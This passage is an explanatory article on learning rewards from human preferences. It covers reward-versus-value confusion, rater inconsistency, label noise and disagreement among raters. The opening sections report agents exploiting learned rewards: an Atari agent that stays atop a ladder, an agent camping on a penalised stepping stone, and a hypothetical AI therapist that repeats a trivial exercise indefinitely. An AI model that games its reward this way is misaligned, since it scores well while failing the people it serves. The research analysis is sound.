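The result is less reassuring if the reward model learns how promising a situation is instead of how good an action is. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to reach a key. Some of the agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues climbed to the top rung and stayed there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) attributes this to confusing reward with value. The top of the ladder is valuable because it leads to the key, but the reward model kept rewarding the agent just for being there.

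They show how severe the effect can be with an example that has three situations: a waiting area, a stepping stone where the agent loses 1 point per step, and a goal worth 100 points. The agent has to cross the stepping stone to reach the goal, and then returns to the waiting area. If it has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the waiting area at each step, the best policy earns about 0.97 points per step. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the stepping stone 5 points. Under the learned reward, staying there earns 5 points per step, while going on to the goal earns only about 1. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

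An advantage would not have this effect, because staying on the stepping stone is worse than moving on and would score below zero. But a reward model can learn advantages only if its input shows what the agent did. The 2017 Atari reward model received four frames and no action. Four frames show some movement, but may not be enough to distinguish a player who is about to leave the ladder from one who will stay.

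Marklund and colleagues imagine the same failure in an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. If the reward model gives credit for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the highest-scoring policy might be to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A developer who noticed this would correct it, but other cases of rewarding an intermediate goal might be harder to spot.

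### Changing the raters to fit the formula

Developers can try to change how raters judge instead of changing the formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this in the van game.

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group and displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This would be impossible in practice, since it requires the reward function that the method is supposed to learn. In the second, groups of ten people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, with practice and feedback. In a repeat of this experiment, people made the final comparisons in a different game, where a spaceship had to reach Earth. In the last experiment, groups of nine people had no special training and only the question changed. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?",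 while the others were asked which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making.

The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Shown the numbers | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Taught the rule | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Taught the rule, then given a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
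| Asked a different question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In all four control groups, people's choices matched regret more often than partial return. Training had a large effect on how often people followed partial return, and rewording the question had a smaller one. Agreement with regret was already higher, so it had less room to increase, and calculating regret seems to have tired people by the second game. The samples were small, and the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants from the question experiment for poor understanding or inattention.

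Closer agreement with the formula did not always produce better policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training led to better reward functions, but in their own results, the reward functions learned from people taught partial return in the original game performed poorly, even though those people followed that rule well. The likely cause is the undetermined constant, since the data contained few clips that ended early. Adding 50 synthetic comparisons of such clips improved the results.

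One objection is that this changes the answers to suit the formula. The trainers told people in the partial-return group not to pick a path just because it might lead to a higher score later. When asked afterwards how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, they averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 in the regret group. Many apparently gave answers they did not entirely believe.

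Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave the person's goal alone and change only how the person expresses it. That fairly describes the van game, where everyone had learned the same point values and the researchers could check the resulting policy against them. The approach also departs less from normal practice than it sounds, because the 2017 contractors were already told to judge only what they could see happening. In Enduro they still favoured progress towards passing a car, and the agent learned better as a result. But when nobody has written the goal down, a developer cannot check whether the training has clarified the raters' answers or replaced their judgement with the developer's.

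### Promises and delayed harm

Regret and partial return both assume that the goal can be described by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no such reward, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when one exists for three classes of goals, including those that involve an attitude to risk.

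Suppose a household robot promises to return a neighbour's ladder by Friday, and a clip from Saturday shows it vacuuming the carpet. Vacuuming is fine if the robot has returned the ladder, but a poor use of its time if it hasn't. If the clip doesn't show whether it has, a reward based only on the clip's observations and actions must be the same in both cases. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) formalizes preferences in which the value of a plan depends on what happened before it.

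One remedy is to add the missing history to the reward model's input. If the input includes a note that the robot still owes someone a ladder, an ordinary reward can penalise every step after Friday while the note remains. *RLAF* (2025) does something similar with an automaton, a simple machine that tracks which stages of a task the agent has completed. The automaton also generates the comparisons, without human raters. But somebody has to know in advance which events matter, and working that out is much of the work of writing a reward by hand.

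Christiano and colleagues suggested another remedy, a recurrent neural network that carries information forward from earlier observations. It could learn what to remember, but only from suitable comparisons. If the robot makes its promise 400 steps before breaking it, no 25-step clip contains both events, and a rater who sees only the clip cannot know that the robot broke a promise.

Delayed harm is a different problem, because an ordinary reward function can often express it. Suppose an agent deletes some backups to free up space, and a disk fails 5,000 steps later. The deletion looks harmless in a short clip, but if raters see the later data loss and the reward model learns to penalise it, reinforcement learning can in principle trace the penalty back to the deletion. The failure must happen before the episode ends and appear in enough clips. In a 10,000-step episode, a random 25-step clip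 has a 0.25 per cent chance of including a given moment. The 5,500 comparisons used for an Atari game contain 11,000 clips, so about 28 of them would show the failure if it happened in every episode. If it happened in one episode in a hundred, probably none would.

### Comparing whole runs

Raters could avoid many of these problems by comparing complete runs, where they can see both the promise and the failure to keep it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole runs in its simulated comparisons because sums over short clips match human judgements poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the sum over steps with a reward that is a function of the entire run. This reward can depend on history, so the best policy may need memory too.

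This approach suits language-model agents, which may use dozens of tools over a long task. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two runs. It covers qualities that a single step may not show, such as whether the agent keeps to a consistent plan and how it recovers from errors. Some runs are natural and others are deliberately altered. Several judges score them, and people audit the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, developers have not yet widely used comparisons of multi-turn interactions in training.

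Comparing whole runs instead of short clips makes it harder to tell which steps deserve credit or blame. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and deletes the backups on the fortieth, a rater who prefers another run gives only one judgment on all 200 calls. The reward model needs many more comparisons to learn that deleting the backups was the mistake, and each comparison takes longer because the rater must read two complete logs.

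## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

The 2017 formula gives a rater a fixed probability of choosing each clip in a pair. To test whether real raters behave this way, researchers can show them the same pair again and measure *test-retest consistency*, which is how often the two judgments match. Two related checks change something that should not affect the answer. A framing check rewords the item without changing its meaning, and an order check swaps the positions of the two options.

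A rater who changes their answer does not necessarily contradict the formula. If the probability of choosing the first option is $p$ on both occasions, then

$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If a rater has a fixed probability $p$ of picking one option and chooses independently each time, they will give the same answer twice 68 per cent of the time when $p$ is 0.8, and 50 per cent of the time when the pair is evenly matched. Low consistency may therefore only mean that the pairs were close. These figures don't hold if $p$ changes between answers, for instance because the rater is tired or the question is worded differently.

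*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gives examples of both inconsistent labels and a probable shift in a rater's standard. Two people labelled passages from research papers, partly by whether they found them annoying, and were shown 80 of the passages again without warning. One person kept 61 of the labels and the other kept 67. Few of the changes added or removed the label "annoying", and those few did not clearly favour either direction. But the second person also called 10.0 per cent of passages from 2026 annoying in a later batch, up from 5.6 per cent in an earlier one, so their standard had probably shifted. Asking for comparisons between passages would cancel some of that shift, as it does for Thurstone's generous judge of handwriting.

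### Slips that cancel and leans that remain

Suppose attentive raters prefer answer A to answer B 60 per cent of the time, and raters are inattentive 20 per cent of the time. If inattentive raters pick at random, A's share is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 58 per cent. If they always pick the longer answer, and B is longer, A's share is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent.

| Number of labels | Chance that most favour A, random slips | Chance that most favour A, lean towards length |
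|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 31% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

More labels correct random errors, but when raters share a bias, they make the wrong result more certain. A reward model rarely gets many labels for the same pair. It averages across similar pairs instead, so a bias does the most harm when it affects a whole class of answers.

Developers can balance out some rater biases by randomising the order of the answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters chose the second answer more often than the first, by 5.1 percentage points. They may have favoured whatever they read last, although stronger models may also have written more of the second answers. If a rater favours one side of the screen, random placement means the bias helps each answer about equally often. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves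 a version of this, showing that under certain conditions, errors that are more likely in one direction have the same effect on training as errors that are equally likely in both. Random placement doesn't correct a preference for long answers, because that preference helps the longer answer wherever it appears.

Raters who work under the same conditions may also make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could change what raters reward, and that averaging their labels would not remove the change if it lasted. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no data yet. By the standard formula for correlated samples, if the errors in any two labels have a correlation of just 0.1, averaging 1,000 labels reduces error only about as much as averaging ten independent ones.

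*LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its labels into random halves. The results from the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. This is good evidence that random errors had averaged out, but it cannot rule out a bias that the raters share, because that bias would appear in both halves.

### One greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

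Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the raters' answers used in RLHF do not express real preferences. They examined two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were.

Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed as a retest, so the team searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated. A small language model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, and the team measured the similarity between lists on a scale where identical lists score 1. The cut-off was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. The team called two ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

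By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent. Both figures probably include legitimate differences. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts and answers, so in the other 71 the rater may have had good reason to give different scores. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, four of which, according to the team, differ in ways that should affect the rating.

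The clearest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which a person rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 and then 15 to an accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, meaning the rater had no real preference and answered because the task required it. They attributed 14 to preferences formed on the spot and four to misreading or confusion about the task. In the remaining case, they thought the rater had a real but unsettled view.

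These categories depend on how the researchers interpreted each exchange, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. A careless movement of the slider could also produce a 10 for a greeting. Because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent, the 44 cases cannot be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves.

The framing check used the seven PluriHarms pairs. Three pairs made the same request in different words, and in 47 of 281 responses the rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful by the team's criteria, but in 31 of 392 responses the rater scored that prompt more than 15 points lower than the other. The team calls these 78 responses, 11.6 per cent of the total, strongly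 inconsistent.

Only some of these differences cancel out when ratings are averaged. For a pair of questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22 per cent of raters gave the two questions scores more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Collecting more ratings would remove most of the inconsistency in the security pair but not the gap in the reactor pair, which is also an inconsistency unless the two reactor requests really differ in harm.

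Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at whether inconsistent raters affect the majority verdict. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. People with below-median variation rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. According to the paper, removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. But in its appendix, 17 prompts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Together these make up 18.7 per cent of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so removing the inconsistent raters alone may change the verdict on closer to 11 per cent.

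The link between consistency and strictness may also come partly from how consistency is measured. Ratings near 100 have little room to vary, so a person who finds everything in a theme very harmful will look more consistent than one who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones.

### The same choice three days later

The PRISM and PluriHarms results concern ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on those ratings. A rater who uses a 100-point scale inconsistently might still choose the same answer every time they compare the same two. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for that reason.

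*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of actual choices. People compared two answers to a question of their own, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68 per cent). They kept to their first choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had called it much better (74 per cent) and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (59 per cent).

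Some of the changes were to "about the same", so the remaining 32 per cent were not all reversals. If we treat them all as reversals, 68 per cent agreement is what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for raters who choose one answer 80 per cent of the time. The result is therefore compatible with stable preferences between fairly close answers. It also limits how well any reward model can do, since even with perfect knowledge of these raters it could predict at most about 80 per cent of their choices.

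The difference between strong and slight preferences is expected, but with so few comparisons, a 15-point gap could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on strong preferences.

Raters can be much more consistent on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No repeated rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than which answer is better, because raters don't have to decide how much accuracy, tone and length matter.

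### Preferences made on the spot

In a 1995 paper, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking in mind before they are asked for one, and instead build a preference from whatever seems relevant at the time. The best-known evidence is an experiment he published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, in which people chose one gamble over another but gave the rejected gamble a higher value when asked to put a number on each. If both answers came from a settled ranking, they should have put the gambles in the same order.

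Ghafouri and colleagues see the same process in a PRISM rater who scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. A rater would find the answer balanced when thinking about fairness and evasive when thinking about usefulness. A choice between two such answers could depend on whether fairness or usefulness came to mind first.

The claim is much weaker when one option is clearly better. Suppose a user asks when the last train leaves, and two answers are identical except that one gives the wrong time. A rater who knows the timetable has to form a judgment on the spot, but would almost certainly form the same one next week. Judging on the spot is a problem only if a small change in the question or the rater's mood would change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that stable preferences probably support judgments about clear differences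 in quality, and their data fit this. On a pair of harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, 89 per cent of raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other, compared with 58 per cent on the reactor pair.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold to their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. In 91 per cent of these 200 trials, they did not object. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet.

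The swap experiment was not a retest. People made their choice before the swap and no longer saw the two answers side by side, so they may have forgotten which they had picked. Some who reported nothing wrong still gave explanations that matched their original choice. The experiment shows that a confident explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference, but it does not show that the first choice was arbitrary.

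### What wrong labels do to a trained model

Researchers can measure how much wrong labels harm a reward model by reversing some labels on purpose. Wu trained two reward models of different sizes on a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Reversing 10 per cent of the labels at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points on test pairs whose labels were left unchanged. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved in the smaller model when about 16 per cent of labels were wrong, and in the larger model when about 33 per cent were.

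In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two answers is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other, so random labelling errors can shrink the gap without changing accuracy. If raters prefer an answer 90 per cent of the time, the log-odds are 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random, the answer wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of comparisons, and the log-odds fall to 1.05. The better answer still scores higher, but the policy has less than half as much to gain by moving towards it, so it will move less under the same KL penalty.

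Label errors have larger effects in experiments that also train a policy. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained the language model Mistral-7B directly on comparisons. An automatic judge then compared its answers with those of a reference model, correcting for length. Mistral won 17.1 per cent of these comparisons before training. After training with a standard method, SimPO, it won 32.1 per cent with the original labels and 25.1 per cent with a fifth of them reversed, so the errors removed nearly half the improvement. Their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose preference looks fragile, raised the win rate to 35.7 per cent with the original labels and 27.8 per cent with a fifth reversed. Both results were better than SimPO's, but the errors removed a similar proportion of the improvement.

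*CompassDPO* (2026) finds the same pattern in safety training. With up to 30 per cent of labels reversed, every method it tests gets worse, including those designed to resist errors.

Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer can do far more harm than random ones. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues trained a smaller model with Direct Preference Optimization and measured how often it gave the preferred answer the higher implied reward. Reversing 10 per cent of labels at random reduced this rate from 63.3 to 62.3 per cent, while reversing the same share to favour shorter answers reduced it to 51.7 per cent, close to guessing. Because the number of wrong labels was the same, the comparison isolates the effect of which labels were wrong, though real raters may not err this consistently.

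The effect of labelling errors also depends on which pairs contain them. Wu reversed 30 per cent of labels in three ways and compared each resulting reward model with one trained on the original labels. The models disagreed with the original on about 20 per cent of test pairs when the reversals were random, 23 per cent when they affected the pairs with the widest score gaps, and 40 per cent when they affected the closest pairs. Raters make most of their errors on close pairs too, but these would probably do less harm than Wu's reversals, because a rater who cannot tell two answers apart would get only about half of those labels wrong, whereas Wu reversed all of them.

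A rater's bias does little harm if it affects every option alike. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded judgments and finds that systematic shifts in how raters use the scale barely change the models' accuracy. Accuracy also held up reasonably well when a quarter of the labels were replaced at random.

Apparent noise in raters' choices is sometimes not entirely random. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's choices contradicted the task's true reward in 60 per cent of comparisons in one dataset and 55 per cent in another, both of a simulated hand manipulating a pen. The paper treats this as noise, but people choosing at random would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless the excess is due to chance, the raters were probably judging by something other than the reward, and more comparisons from them would not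 help.

### Better noise models and repeated questions

One reply is that reward models can learn where mistakes are likely. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write the probability of a recorded choice as

$$\tilde P = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the probability without mistakes and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the label is reversed. The 2017 assumption that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time is the same formula with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ for every pair. Xu and colleagues instead estimate $\varepsilon$ for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model scores them. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, training ignores the label. Above 0.5, it can treat the label as evidence for the opposite choice. That would correct a slip, but it could also overrule a rater who had noticed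 something the model had missed.

The same difficulty affects estimates of how many labels are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software to flag suspicious labels in public datasets. It flagged 3.6 per cent in one human-labelled dataset and 47.8 per cent in another. Without a retest, we can't tell how many of the flagged labels the raters would change. Pan and colleagues' method leaves out some of the labels that fit badly with those of similar answers. *RLTHF* (2025) reverses 20 to 25 per cent of the human labels in two datasets because they didn't match a model's output. Policies trained on the altered labels won more comparisons, which suggests that the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced, at least by that evaluation's standard.

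Developers can also test their methods on imperfect synthetic raters. The ones in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) make random mistakes, weight some parts of a clip more than others, skip pairs in which neither clip is good, and rate close pairs as equal.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a richer noise model could fit many of these patterns, but argue that the remedy depends on the cause. The developer should discard the label if a rater has no preference about a greeting, but ask a better question if the preference depends on the wording. A single estimate of $\varepsilon$ does not distinguish these two cases.

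Raters can sometimes report that they are unable to judge. The 2017 interface had a "can't tell" button separate from the one for ties, so a rater's ignorance didn't count as evidence that two clips were equally good. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when people can say "I don't know". Neither button helps when a rater wrongly believes they can tell which clip is better.

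Repeating items is a more direct check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session. By their estimate, a 5 per cent repetition rate would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Someone who is consistent on 16 of 20 repeats could plausibly have a true consistency rate from about 60 to 95 per cent, so this many repeats is enough to find people who answer at random, but not to rank careful raters.

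A developer could then give consistent raters more influence:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_a w_a\, \text{loss}_a$$

Here $\text{loss}_a$ is the loss on rater $a$'s answers and $w_a$ is that rater's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predict which raters will be inconsistent, so a developer would have to estimate the weights from repeated items. They leave open whether weighting improves the trained model. Developers also want more from a rater than consistency. Someone who always picks the longer answer would pass every retest and get the highest weight.

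## What is learned when raters disagree with one another

A user asks a chatbot whether their first novel is ready to send to publishers. One answer lists the book's weaknesses and the other is mostly encouraging. Two raters, asked to pick the more helpful answer, choose differently. One may have made a mistake, such as missing that the encouraging answer gets the plot wrong. They may have understood "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as kind. Or they may have understood it the same way but disagree about whether honesty matters more than sparing someone's feelings.

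Raters may disagree because someone made a mistake, because the instruction is unclear, or because their values differ. A single reward model treats all three as random variation around one shared preference. More labels average out mistakes, and a clearer instruction can settle what "helpful" means, but neither removes a difference in values. Mistakes are often not the main cause of disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) cites analyses of preference datasets that trace disagreement to vague tasks, differences in style and answers that refuse the request.

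### How often raters agree

The best-known agreement rates come from early RLHF projects. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, reported 72.6 per cent agreement among the raters who labelled the training data and 77.3 per cent among a separate group. In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons.

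An agreement rate of 73 per cent can arise in very different ways. Every rater might have the same 84 per cent chance of picking the better answer. Alternatively, 84 per cent of raters might always pick one answer and the rest always pick the other. Or raters might agree completely on 46 per cent of pairs and guess on the others.

### A majority with little at stake

Suppose 60 per cent of raters gain 1 from option X, compared with leaving things as they are, and 40 per cent lose 10. If everyone votes in their own interest, X wins 60 per cent of comparisons, although its average effect is

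$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-10) = -3.4$$

If 60% of raters choose X and 40% choose the alternative, the reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in favour of X, which is the log-odds of that split. It would learn the same gap however much the minority lost, because a choice records which option a person prefers and not how much it matters to them.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves most users a little reading but leaves some poorer students without the information they need to pay for college.

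Raters choose less consistently when their preferences are weak, so their votes can reveal some of how strongly they feel. Suppose 60 per cent of raters gain 1 from X and the other 40 per cent lose 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group picks X only 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never does, so X gets 44 per cent of the votes and loses. But the logistic curve soon flattens, so strong and very strong preferences produce nearly the same votes. If the majority gains 3 instead of 1, X wins 57 per cent of comparisons even though its average effect is still negative, at −2.2.

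Developers can also ask raters how strong their preference is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) discusses several methods that use such answers, including the losses in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that give strong preferences more weight. This helps if "much better" means roughly the same to everyone. A wealthy student who finds the grant information tedious and a poor student who depends on it could both choose "much better", even though the information matters more to the poor student.

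### Pooled choices work like a Borda count

In an election decided by *Borda count*, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks below them. For pairwise choices, Siththaranjan and colleagues define the Borda count of an answer $a$ as its average probability of winning:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

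Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is its size. The probabilities pool everyone's choices. With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a fitted reward model ranks answers in this order, as it did in Xing's three-answer example. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds for any hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions.

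If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the Borda order generally matches the order of average value, so ordinary mistakes do little harm to the ranking. The two orders can differ when some answers divide people more than others.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which three groups of equal size compare summaries. Applying the Bradley–Terry model to each group separately gives the last row.

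| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to people who want detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to people who want brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to people who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest score. Its lead is tiny because people with mild preferences often pick the summary they value less. If everyone always picked the summary they valued more, the medium one would win two-thirds of its comparisons.

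How often an answer is sampled can also change which of the others wins, even if nobody ranks that answer first. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups value three answers differently. The first group values A at 6, B at 1 and C at 4, while the second values A at 3, B at 9 and C at 4. B has the highest average value and comes first when C makes up 2 per cent of the sampled answers, but A overtakes B when C makes up 4 per cent.

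Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued the four possible replies, which ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The third reply ranked first by Borda count, though it was each group's second or third choice, while "not at all likely" had the highest average value. A moderate change in how often each reply appeared in comparisons also changed the Borda winner. This is more an illustration than a test, because the respondents described their own plans rather than comparing answers, and the researchers selected the question.

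Borda counts also reward tactical voting. A rater who wants answer A to win, and sees B as its main rival, can help A by voting for a poor answer C over B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF gives raters the same incentive.

### One reward model for two sets of instructions

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot comparisons, is a well-documented example of disagreement caused by instructions. Raters picked the more helpful and honest answer in one half of the dataset and the less harmful answer in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

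| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model often let helpfulness outweigh harm, instead of learning to be helpful with ordinary requests and cautious with dangerous ones. Each rater may have followed their instructions perfectly, so the problem would remain even with error-free labels. The experiment tested only reward models, but a policy trained on the combined scores would be rewarded more for the harmful answer in a quarter of these cases.

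### Why anonymous choices hide the groups

Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. Everyone's preference may waver from one moment to the next, or half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other. Or nobody may prefer either, and the interface forces them to choose. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases. A developer who knew the cause would average out the noise in the first case, give the two groups different answers in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

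Showing the pair to the same rater again provides some of the missing information. If $D$ is the probability that two labels disagree, then

$$D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement between people, from 0 to 1. With an even split, two different raters disagree half the time in all three cases. A wavering rater also disagrees with themselves half the time, so $\tau$ is 0. A firm rater never does, so $\tau$ is 1. Repeats still cannot separate wavering from having no preference, which requires a "no preference" button. The calculation also assumes that raters do not simply remember and repeat their first answer.

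Comparing many different pairs does not necessarily reveal the groups either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 survey by Raheja and Pochhi, states that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of rater and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. The survey credits this result to "Qin et al.", but it comes from *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025). Their proof uses two equally large groups with exactly opposite preferences, so the pooled vote on every pair is 50–50, just as it would be if no rater had a preference.

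Asking people to pick the best of three answers can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half of people value long, medium and short answers at 3, 0 and −3, and the other half at −3, 0 and 3. Under the three-option version of the Bradley–Terry model, about 48 per cent of people pick the long answer, 48 per cent the short one and 5 per cent the medium one. Indifferent people would pick each a third of the time. Drawing on a 2012 result from economics, Chidambaram and colleagues show that one such choice per person is enough to recover the distribution of tastes, given unlimited people, sufficiently varied answers and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

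Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that pairwise choices are enough if the developer knows which ones came from the same person and has enough of them. Three-way choices are therefore not strictly necessary, contrary to the survey's wording. The number of pairwise choices needed grows with the number of features in the reward, so it would be huge for a realistic reward model.

In a test with simulated raters, two of the three personality types were exact opposites. Training on three-way choices raised accuracy from 51.5 to 58.4 per cent for one of these types and from 55.0 to 58.4 per cent for the other. Accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent. Models trained with much more data and the raters' true types reached 71 to 77 per cent, so three-way choices closed only part of the gap for the two opposite types.

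### How far the average can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of pooling as *distortion*: the average value people could get from the best policy, divided by what they get from the learned one, in the worst case. They assume that each person values answers between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley–Terry model of their own. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

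$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The limit is 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1 and 2.5 when $\beta$ is 5. It rises with reliability because firm choices carry less information about intensity.

An example with $\beta = 5$ and many possible answers shows where the loss comes from. About 20 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always votes for the special answer, and the majority votes against it only 62 per cent of the time, so every comparison splits evenly. The special answer has an average value of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the votes can't be used to identify it, so any method has to guess and will usually be wrong when there are many answers.

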